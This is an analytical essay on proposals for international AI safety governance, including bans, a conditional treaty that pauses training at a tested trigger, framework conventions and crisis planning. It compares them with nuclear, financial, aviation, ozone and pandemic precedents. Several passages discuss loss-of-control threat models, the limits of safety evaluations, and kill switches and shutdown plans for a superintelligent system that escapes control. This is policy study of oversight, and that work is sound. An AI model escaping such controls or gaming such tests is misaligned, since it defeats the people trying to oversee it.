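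An early ban must define something nobody has built. Legislators can list traits that might lead to superintelligence, but current systems may already have them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises this objection to a bill in the US Congress, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own account. A compute threshold is easier to apply but cruder. The treaty that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil in 2023 would regulate models above 10^21 operations, and its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the number.

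Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, objects to any ban that lasts until somebody proves superintelligence safe. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he asks how anyone could prove that without building it. He concludes that governments would have to set up an approved institution to build it, and he considers a consortium of states with armies and police the worst possible developer.

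Ball's inference fits some of the proposals. Miotti and Wasil also suggested a "Multinational AGI Consortium" that would develop models above 10^24 operations, and the CIGI proposal includes a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and her co-authors don't exempt any such laboratory from their treaty, so the objection is weaker against their proposal. A government could also keep a ban in place indefinitely, without promising anyone a chance to prove safety, but it would give up whatever benefits superintelligence might bring.

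### Agreeing now on a trigger

In late 2024, Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME, meant for governments to sign before they agreed on how near the danger was. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Barten built on a paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that recommended "if-then commitments", which take effect when tests find a specified dangerous capability.

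A sceptic could in principle sign such a treaty. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". A government that agreed with him would expect AI never to reach the trigger and the treaty to restrict it little. Barten thinks that one more breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind modern language models, might shorten the remaining time to a few months of training, so he wants the rules in place beforehand.

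National AI safety institutes would declare the trigger, because they know how to test models and are independent of the companies. Barten's article left them to work out how close was too close. The version he published with Scholefield and Martin in 2025 is more detailed:

1. The institutes set a compute threshold and revise it as technology changes.
2. Developers above the threshold let public testers examine each model's internal workings during training, at intervals that the institutes approve. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
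3. The institutes may ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level.
4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, member states make the developer pause.

An international institution might carry out inspections, but enforcement would stay with the states.

The tests are the first weak point. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's own statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Rewording a question slightly can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Positive results are also ambiguous, because, as the researcher Luca Righetti notes, a model that fails a test of dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He recommends designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as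 a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

The treaty is also vague about what happens when tests are inconclusive, which could be the result for most models with current tests. It asks that the institutes be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it requires a pause only when they find the risk unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes.

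Numerical limits don't solve this problem. In 2024 Barten suggested that developers show a loss-of-control risk below 0.002% a year, which he described as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites a US goal of less than 0.01% a year for damage to a reactor core, five times as high. Reactor engineers can estimate such risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable record of a system escaping control.

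The alarm might also come too late. Suppose the institutes test a model every 13 weeks, and it gains a dangerous ability one week after a test, so nobody notices for 12 weeks. If the institutes then take eight weeks to confirm the result and the government takes four to order a pause, training will have continued for 24 weeks after the model gained the ability. That is about as long as the "few months" in which Barten fears a breakthrough could produce human-level AI. A lower trigger would give more warning, but the evidence would be weaker and false alarms more common. Whoever chooses the treaty's threshold therefore still faces Collingridge's dilemma.

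Even when a finding is timely and accurate, somebody must be willing to announce it. Tests that require deep access may be possible only in the developer's own country, so an American or Chinese institute would have to declare that a company from its own country had met the trigger. Each government would be asking its own officials to halt a leading domestic company, possibly while a rival kept training. Some institutes also have no right to test companies' models. RUSI notes that the UK institute does so only with the companies' consent.

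These problems make the trigger unreliable, but governments could still act faster with a signed treaty than without one, because they would already have agreed on the threshold, the testers and the duty to pause. In an emergency, they would have only the facts left to argue about.

### Building in stages

A framework convention lets states agree on the easy parts first. In the plan by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, states would sign a broad treaty with three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. The treaty would create a conference of member states, which would negotiate separate protocols with binding duties. The plan lists nine possible subjects for these protocols, from benefit-sharing to military AI, and puts public safety among the first because the harm could be extreme and might come within a few years.

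The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under international standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, whose risks were tolerable but too serious to leave to competing companies. Nobody could develop systems in the fourth tier until better safeguards existed.

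This system would need five institutions: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. Existing organisations could fill some of these roles, and a core group of states could adopt the protocol before others joined.

The tiers are meant to deal with uncertainty about the pace of AI. If progress is slow and control methods improve, national governments handle almost everything and the laboratory has little to do. If capabilities advance quickly but control methods do not improve, more systems move into the upper tiers and even the laboratory holds back from the most powerful ones. Where scientists disagree about a system's risk, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. States could therefore tighten or relax the rules without a new treaty, much as Collingridge would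 have wanted.

A government that likes the principles but dislikes inspection may also join the convention, take credit for it, and refuse the protocol. Cass-Beggs and his co-authors suggest leaving most new institutions to later protocols so that states can agree on the convention faster, which increases this risk. The legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, also favour a framework convention but would write more into it at the start: a list of protocols with negotiating deadlines, a description of how verification will work, and an institution to carry it out. To attract members, they would offer access to markets and a share of the benefits. Their design seems safer, although it makes the convention harder to negotiate.

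In another CIGI paper, Harris and Deb propose a way to start without a treaty. Philanthropists would fund an Interim International AI Institution for three years, after which it could pass to the UN. It would employ 50 to 60 experts in one place and cost tens of millions of dollars. The UK government committed more, £100 million over two years, when it announced its own safety institute in 2023. Harris and Deb cite Ted Turner's 1997 gift of $1 billion to UN causes as a sign that private money can strengthen international institutions quickly.

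The staff would help any government writing AI laws, coordinate standards bodies, and build a prototype of a global system for licensing and registering AI. They would also record what worked and recommend what should replace the interim body. It is called "interim" because only a body with a democratic mandate could last.

Without that mandate, the institution couldn't require companies to disclose anything, and governments might suspect its donors of influencing its decisions. Much of its proposed work also concerns harms such as discrimination and fake sexual images, so its staff wouldn't necessarily know how to inspect a frontier developer. But it would be cheap to run as an experiment and easy to close, and a tested licensing system could save time later.

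### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any of these plans will produce binding limits under present conditions. They name four barriers:

- The leading powers have reasons to refuse. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to, so it sees no need for a treaty to do so, while China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models.
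- International institutions lack technical staff and powers of enforcement, and UN negotiations by consensus tend towards whatever the least willing member will accept.
- Private companies have far more money and information than their regulators. One estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act.
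- Governments and the public disagree about basic facts and about whose evidence to trust, so they can't settle how large the risk is or whether somebody has broken a rule.

A crisis could weaken some of these barriers by making inaction worse than cooperation. It would draw attention to the danger, speed up decisions and make it harder for any one party to block them. The opportunity to act would be brief. Wilkinson and her co-authors draw these conclusions from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They cite the pandemic as a warning that even an enormous shock may produce little lasting cooperation.

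They expect the best results from a crisis with an obvious cause that hurts all major powers about equally. It should also fall in a field with respected experts and existing institutions. Governments, companies and international organisations can prepare in five ways:

- They can draft treaties in advance, with fixed core duties and optional parts to suit different emergencies. Diplomats had a full draft of limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Hotlines between governments and regular contact between technical experts would also help.
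- Governments can give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and pass laws that grant temporary powers under defined conditions, subject to the courts.
- Developers can build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which shut a system down. The institutes' international network could host rapid-response teams, while governments fund monitoring tools such as chips that report where and how somebody is using them.
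- Allied states can agree on how to investigate an incident and announce its cause together, and rehearse with simulated crises.
- Companies can settle their emergency roles beforehand, and richer states can help poorer ones prepare so that they have a say in whatever follows.

Jon Truby proposes something similar for a superintelligent system that escapes control. The NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises his idea as a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised communication channel.

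Preparing to act after a crisis helps only if people survive the first one with working governments. An article in The Spectator Australia says that with superintelligent AI there would be "no chance for inquiries, apologies, or promises to do better next time". If one in ten first crises were beyond recovery, even perfect preparation for the aftermath would fail one time in ten. The Chatham House paper calls its own approach "explicitly second-best" and says it would be better for states to agree before a crisis.

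The kind of crisis also matters. A payment failure that hit every major economy on the same day would meet most of the conditions for cooperation. A loss-of-control incident might not, because governments could mistake it for a deliberate attack, as Xiao fears, and argue for months about the cause. Governments might therefore create an agency for payment systems after the first kind of crisis and still have nothing suited to the second.

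Preparing a treaty in advance also faces some of the barriers to negotiating one now. States must still agree on its main duties, its wording, how to carry it out and, in general terms, how to enforce it, which is most of what an ordinary negotiation covers. Wilkinson and her co-authors reply that officials can discuss a draft more freely when nobody has to sign it or pay for it yet. This is plausible for hotlines and technical definitions, but less so for inspections, since China's objection to showing outsiders its models also applies to a draft.

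### How far the plans fit together

Most of these plans differ in what they would do first, and governments could pursue several at once.

| Plan | What happens before an emergency | What brings binding limits | Are the US and China needed at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency now | Shared evidence, testing standards and incident reports | Left open | No |
| Prohibition now | A ban | National law, then a treaty | No, if a coalition begins |
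| Conditional treaty | Audits above a compute threshold | A finding by safety institutes | Yes |
| Framework convention | Common aims and regular meetings | A later protocol | No, if a core group begins |
| Crisis preparation | Drafts, hotlines and emergency powers | A deal after the crisis | Only for the deal |

For example, a coalition could found Chesterman and Hall's agency and use its staff to develop common tests. Its members could sign a framework convention and draft a safety protocol that included Barten's conditional pause. If Washington and Beijing refused to join, the draft would still be ready for the crisis that Wilkinson and her co-authors expect, and the experts would already know one another. Each step would reduce the advance warning that governments needed.

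Some disagreements would remain. Miotti thinks letting companies keep working towards superintelligence is already dangerous, while Barten's treaty lets them continue until the institutes object. Cass-Beggs and his co-authors want a joint laboratory for systems too risky for companies, but Ball thinks such a laboratory would itself be dangerous. Supporters of a conditional treaty need the two leading powers to take part from the start, whereas Chesterman and Hall would rather begin without them.

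The plans also compete for the same public concern and diplomatic effort. A government that has just joined an advisory agency can tell worried voters that it has acted, and may then feel less pressure to accept inspections. Supporters of a weak early body could reduce that risk by setting a date in its founding agreement for members to vote on stronger powers.

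## How long earlier international bodies took, and what set them off

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed international safeguards to check that nobody diverted civilian nuclear material into weapons. The first international inspection of a reactor took place in 1962. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, however, governments agreed on two nuclear treaties in five months. A body's lead time is the time from the first serious proposal to the day it can do its work. It has depended on how frightened governments were, but at least as much on whether an organisation already existed and how much power states had to give up.

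### The Baruch Plan

International control of the atomic bomb was proposed before the bomb was built. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr suggested it to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. In September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, recommended inspections by an international organisation and warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb slightly later than that, in August 1949.

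Plans for international control of atomic energy advanced quickly after Hiroshima. Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission in December 1945, and the General Assembly authorised it a month later. By March 1946 a group of American advisers, whose leading expert was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They didn't think inspections alone would be enough. Their proposed Atomic Development Authority would take over the world's uranium and all the dangerous work, and spread its plants among several countries so that no state would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

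Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as chief negotiator, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. According to the text in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His most contentious addition was that violators would be punished swiftly and no Security Council member could veto the punishment.

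The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. Each plan required the other side to move first. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have quit and kept both the valuable intelligence and all its bombs. Gromyko wanted the ban in place before anyone discussed how to verify compliance.

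The commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* dates the vote to 31 December. The plan never took effect, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. According to the Department of Energy, it was dead by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948.

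Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed secrets that the Soviet Union considered vital to its survival. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb anyway, because the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and they expected their monopoly to last for years. As late as 1948, Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart.

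Baruch's vanity also played a part. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he made such an issue of the veto that he left himself little room to compromise. Critics pointed out at the time that the veto hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by going to war.

Moscow may have seen the Baruch Plan as a way to cement American dominance, but Stalin's files suggest that his determination to have a bomb was a deeper obstacle. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that he had launched a crash programme to build one in August 1945. He approved a proposal for permanent international inspections in November 1946, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would never have given up his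 own bomb. A fairer plan might therefore have failed as well.

This attempt came early by most standards. Only one country had the weapon, although the Soviet programme was already under way when the talks began. Everybody had also seen what the weapon could do to a city. The attempt's failure suggests that neither an early start nor a terrible demonstration is enough to bring governments together.

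### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* of 8 December 1953, US President Eisenhower (1953) revived the idea of a nuclear agency but asked for much less. The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, and he expected more countries to learn how to make nuclear weapons. His agency would store uranium and other nuclear material donated by the leading powers and share it out for medicine, farming and electricity. The proposal put off the argument about inspection. He considered it a great advantage that states could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that a worldwide inspection system would cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency, now the best-known inspectorate in the world, grew out of this proposal.

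According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016), 81 nations approved the agency's statute on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957, three years and seven months after the speech. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts from the failed attempts of the 1940s and gets more than ten years. Both figures are correct, so any lead time quoted for the IAEA needs a stated starting point.

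The agency was founded without a working inspectorate. Grumm, in *IAEA safeguards*, recalls that in 1959 the safeguards division had five professionals, two secretaries, no inspectors and no separate budget. The agency's board approved its first set of rules in 1961, which covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. The first inspection followed in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

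Even those rules needed large concessions. Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the statute, lists some of them (2007). Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government chose the port or airport they used and the roads they took, and it could insist that its officials accompany them everywhere.

Several governments disliked the idea of safeguards. The Soviet Union called them a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries. Some Western European states wanted to protect Euratom, their own nuclear organisation, and India distrusted any international control of its young nuclear industry. Trade gradually overcame some of this resistance. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, all requiring safeguards, and it later transferred many of the checks to the IAEA. India and its supporters accepted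 IAEA safeguards only when they realised they couldn't get American civilian nuclear technology without them.

The Soviet Union unexpectedly changed sides in 1963. Fischer thinks calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis helped, as did a quarrel with China, which had turned on Moscow after receiving its help with a bomb. But he gives most weight to Soviet worries about West Germany's nuclear programme. The near-disaster in Cuba may therefore have made cooperation easier, while fear of West Germany gave Moscow a reason to want it.

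Negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1965. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons had to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, whereas earlier agreements had covered only particular plants or shipments. The agency approved a system for these safeguards in 1971. West Germany and Japan, two of the countries that most worried their neighbours, didn't ratify the treaty until 1975–76, thirty years after the first public proposal.

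Their ratification then left the agency short of trained people. Grumm describes a period when the agency couldn't recruit fast enough to keep up with the number of new sites, although it already had more than a decade of experience. It had about 40 inspectors in 1970 and 120 in 1980.

RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the shock of Hiroshima does not by itself explain this treaty. One study that Hatz reviews argues that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. AI may never bring about the same conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A leading country might always have a reason to keep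 developing it.

The nuclear record also makes the UN advisers' estimate of 36 months for AI verification look optimistic. The IAEA took about five years from its founding to inspect one research reactor. Some of that delay was political, and civil nuclear power was still young, so an AI inspectorate might go faster because it would have large data centres to visit from the start. But its founders would still have to agree on what inspectors could look at, and reaching that agreement is what took the IAEA so long.

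### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until instruments in Sweden detected the fallout two days later. States adopted two conventions at a special session of the IAEA's General Conference on 26 September. One requires countries to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and offer emergency help. The notification convention came into force in October, six months after the explosion.

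Wilkinson and colleagues, Chatham House researchers who want governments to prepare for an AI crisis, use Chernobyl as one of their main examples. They say Cold War tensions had blocked such conventions before the accident. They credit the later agreement partly to the IAEA, which gave governments somewhere to negotiate, and partly to a danger to human life that clearly crossed borders.

The agency was 29 years old by then and had already published guidelines on both subjects, which gave the negotiators a good deal to work from. They also asked relatively little of states, which had to report an accident but didn't have to let a foreign inspector close a badly run reactor. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It sets binding duties on how they regulate their nuclear power plants, but it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports,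 and there was still no international power to shut down a reactor.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to no international convention, even though it severely shocked the American nuclear industry and the International Atomic Energy Agency could have hosted negotiations. Very little radiation escaped, so other governments had less reason to demand one. An AI accident that mostly hurt people in the developer's own country might likewise lead to little beyond national rules.

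### The financial crisis

The banking crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values worldwide, according to a figure cited by Wilkinson and colleagues. In April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks and coordinate regulation.

Governments created the Financial Stability Board in seven months by enlarging the Financial Stability Forum and giving it a stronger mandate. The G7 countries had set up the forum ten years earlier, in 1999, after a crisis in Asia. Central banks and finance ministries already had expert staff, emergency powers and colleagues abroad whom they knew. The board's quick creation is therefore weak evidence that governments could found an AI inspectorate in seven months after a disaster.

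The reforms did include something close to the triggers that some AI treaties propose. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision, extra planning requirements and a capital surcharge. The board published its first list of such banks in 2011. The scores use figures such as a bank's size and its lending to other banks, but AI safety institutes don't yet have a measure of danger to use so mechanically.

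The speed of the response also had a drawback. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the new rules, because rich economies dominated the institutions that wrote them. Wilkinson and her co-authors think this entrenched inequalities that persist today, and concede that people still dispute how successful the response was.

### WannaCry, COVID-19 and the four factors

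From finance, a cyberattack and a pandemic, the Chatham House paper draws four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance.

- Framing affects whether people see an event as an isolated failure or as a common threat. British policymakers framed COVID-19 as a security threat, which allowed them to use resources that would otherwise have been unavailable.
- Somebody must have the authority to decide quickly, and others must accept it as legitimate. If they don't, the response stalls or splits up.
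- Decisions need existing channels, such as laws, international forums and emergency procedures. A crisis speeds up the use of these channels but rarely creates them.
- The main parties need aligned incentives, so that they still support the reforms when the emergency is over. This often takes people who spend years building coalitions for a policy.

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands money to release them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering an internet address. The attack disrupted over a third of England's National Health Service trusts and cost the service £92 million. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed the update.

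The British government then centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Its National Cyber Security Centre was very new, but had been able to coordinate the response because people respected its technical expertise. The attack changed little internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues say it helped to clarify that states should not target services such as hospitals, but UN experts had drawn up norms for behaviour in cyberspace in 2015, two years before WannaCry. The paper says the attack "produced minimal international governance" because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

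The World Health Organization already existed when COVID-19 broke out. It declared an international emergency in January 2020 and issued plans and regular reports, but countries still acted separately. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the declaration. The agreement's guidance on sharing vaccines fairly and paying for preparation is either missing or non-binding.

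The Chatham House team blames disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, competition for vaccines and a WHO that was already weak and could not enforce anything. Those explanations are plausible, and they show that having an existing organisation isn't enough by itself. WHO had the mandate, staff and decades of experience, but it couldn't make governments act together.

The four factors are useful as a checklist but hard to use for prediction. Nobody can measure in advance how legitimate an authority will seem or how well incentives will align, and afterwards it is easy to find legitimacy and alignment wherever things went well. The list also changes in the paper's explanation of the response to the financial crisis, where a clear cause and equally shared harm replace framing and aligned incentives. The new factors are at best similar to the ones they replace.

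### Aviation and ozone

In November 1944, during the Second World War, delegates from more than 50 states met in Chicago to agree on rules for civil aviation. They finished the Chicago Convention on 7 December. It came into force in April 1947 and established ICAO. A provisional organisation did the work from 1945 until then, which is a useful precedent for Harris and Deb's proposal for an interim AI institution.

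Governments held the conference because they expected air travel to grow after the war and needed common rules so that aircraft from one country could land safely in another. No air disaster prompted it. They were also revising an older arrangement, a 1919 convention that had created an international commission for air navigation. The Soviet Union stayed away from Chicago and joined ICAO only in 1970, so the organisation wrote global standards without one of the two superpowers for 23 years.

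This is a good example of acting early, but the founders chose the easier half of the problem, civil safety. Zaidi and Dafoe note that people had been proposing international control of aviation since 1920, and they consider those efforts the next-best comparison after the early nuclear plans. Even after bombers destroyed cities across Europe and Asia, governments kept control of their air forces. Civil safety also took time, as ICAO began compulsory audits of its members only in 1999, more than half a century after the convention came into force.

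In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 states signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which did set limits, followed in September 1987 and came into force at the start of 1989.

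Governments took nearly 11 years after the warning to agree on a convention that set no limits, and another two and a half to add limits. A supporter of the framework conventions described earlier could fairly call this a success, because the first treaty gave states a place to negotiate and they were already meeting when the evidence worsened.

The Antarctic discovery was alarming, but it wasn't a disaster like Chernobyl. Negotiators agreed on the protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole. They acted on a forecast and a disturbing measurement, without waiting for widespread harm to people. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a test result that governments on all sides accepted as a bad sign. Ozone was easier in this respect because any country could measure the same atmosphere with its own instruments, without a company's permission.

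### The cases together

The table dates "real powers" from the first time a body could inspect or a binding rule applied. For finance, where national regulators hold the legal powers, it uses the date of the first list of banks subject to extra requirements.

| Case | First serious proposal or warning | Founding or adoption | First real powers | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1944, before the bomb was ready | Never | Never | The atomic bomb |
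| IAEA | November 1945; revived December 1953 | July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | End of the US monopoly and trade in reactors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Negotiations from 1965 | July 1968 | In force 1970; full inspection system 1971 | Fear of more nuclear states |
| Chernobyl conventions | Guidelines before the accident | September 1986 | October 1986, a duty to notify | Reactor explosion, April 1986 |
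| Financial Stability Board | Forum founded in 1999 | April 2009 | First list of banks, 2011 | Banking crisis, 2007–08 |
| ICAO | Earlier convention, 1919 | December 1944 | Convention in force, April 1947 | Expected growth in air travel |
| Ozone treaties | Scientific warning, 1974 | Convention 1985, protocol 1987 | Limits in force, 1989 | A forecast, then the ozone hole |
| WannaCry | Norms agreed in 2015 | No new body | None | Ransomware attack, May 2017 |
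| COVID-19 | WHO already existed | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | None comparable | Pandemic from 2020 |

The two quickest responses, to Chernobyl and the banking crisis, each used an organisation that was at least ten years old. Neither gave international officials a new power to inspect private companies or close anything. Inspection of sensitive sites by foreigners, the power most like the one many people want for AI, took the longest and developed gradually, from one small reactor to whole national industries.

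### What so few cases can show

These cases are not a random sample. Wilkinson and her co-authors chose their three main ones because the responses differed: a strong intervention, an informal network and a hasty improvisation. That is a sensible way to look for lessons, but all three cases begin with a crisis, so they can't show how often governments act without one.

The more serious problem is that people remember the crises that changed something. Suppose the world had 20 serious technological crises in a century, four of which led to a new international body, and governments founded one more body without a crisis. A historian who studied the five bodies would find a crisis behind 80% of them and might conclude that international governance comes from crises. But a government that waited for the next crisis would have only a 20% chance that it led to a new body. These numbers are invented,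 but the gap between the two percentages is the reason to be careful with lists of crises that worked.

This section includes five large shocks: Hiroshima, Chernobyl, the banking crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. Two of them led to a new international agreement or organisation within a year. Even after a demonstration as horrifying as Hiroshima, governments took 12 years to create an agency, despite a great deal of serious diplomacy. These cases show that a shock doesn't reliably bring governments to agreement, but two out of five shouldn't be read as a general rate, since a different choice of cases would change it.

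Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear years as close to a single observation, because one different event could have changed the whole outcome. They therefore put less weight on the Baruch Plan's failure than on how decisions were made: who misread whom, how secrecy affected the debate, and how domestic politics influenced the choices. Those details are better evidence for AI than the final vote, although the technologies differ greatly.

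Chatham House claims more broadly that durable governance regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone". Ozone is the best case against this, since governments signed one treaty before the ozone hole became known and a second before they were sure of its cause. Aviation, at least for civil safety, and the International Telegraph Union also count against it. States founded the union in 1865 because messages had to cross borders. The paper's own example of early drafting, the Kigali Amendment, didn't need a sudden disaster either.

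Most of this doesn't refute the claim, because the claim includes the word "alone". A defender could say that the ozone hole helped bring about the Montreal Protocol and that the war made the Chicago Convention possible. Read that way, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because some alarming event precedes almost any treaty if one looks back far enough. The cases support a weaker claim, that foresight has been enough for common standards, for research and, once, for strict limits on a group of chemicals. In none of them did foresight or crisis lead quickly to intrusive inspections between rivals.

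Several of the bodies that began without a disaster offered their members something they wanted, such as routes for airlines and foreign customers for telegraph companies. Incentives like these explain the IAEA better than fear does, because many states accepted inspections in order to buy reactors. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to certified countries would offer a similar bargain without requiring an accident first. It would depend mostly on the United States, which would have to want the inspections as much as it once wanted them for its reactors.

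## What made earlier bodies effective or symbolic

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and his colleagues pooled decades of earlier research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and found that, outside trade and finance, most of the international treaties researchers had measured made no detectable difference to the problems they address. A treaty on AI safety would probably count as a security treaty, and security is one of the fields with disappointing results. But some bodies have a much better record than others.

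### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Hoffman's team worked on the study for ten years. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier. The final analysis covered 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

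In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters wanted, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. One of the largest falls in child labour came with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which is mostly about import duties. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and expect few consequences for breaking them.

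The team also compared four ways of holding states to their promises: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they included enforcement.

Inspections are a form of oversight, but this result is only weak evidence against them, because oversight under human rights treaties usually means a committee that reads governments' own reports, rather than inspectors who can enter a building. The result also fits the two-state game described earlier, in which even perfect inspectors can't deter cheating without a penalty.

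Poirier told Nautilus that treaties among fewer than about five countries had more impact than those with hundreds of signatories, perhaps because the members already thought alike. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the day a treaty was signed, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations themselves influence governments. Another explanation is that governments tend to sign once they have already decided to change.

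### Organisations that only go on meeting

A failed treaty can leave behind an organisation with an office, a budget and an annual meeting. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) measured how common this is by classifying 70 international organisations that promote free trade among their members for each year between 1948 and 2013.

She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted. The model uses the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. She counted an organisation as a "zombie" if it still operated but its members traded less than predicted, and as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* left it out or listed it as inactive. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and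 10% were dead.

An organisation can move between these categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, went 18 years without a full meeting, and Gray coded it as a zombie until it revived after the Arab Spring. The measure also does not count success in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade, but many people consider it the best peacekeeping organisation in Africa.

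Zombie organisations are close to what critics mean by a symbolic AI body. They would be harder to identify in AI safety, because no model predicts how many disasters would happen without the organisation. If an AI body met every year and no catastrophe occurred, it might look successful even if none would have occurred without it.

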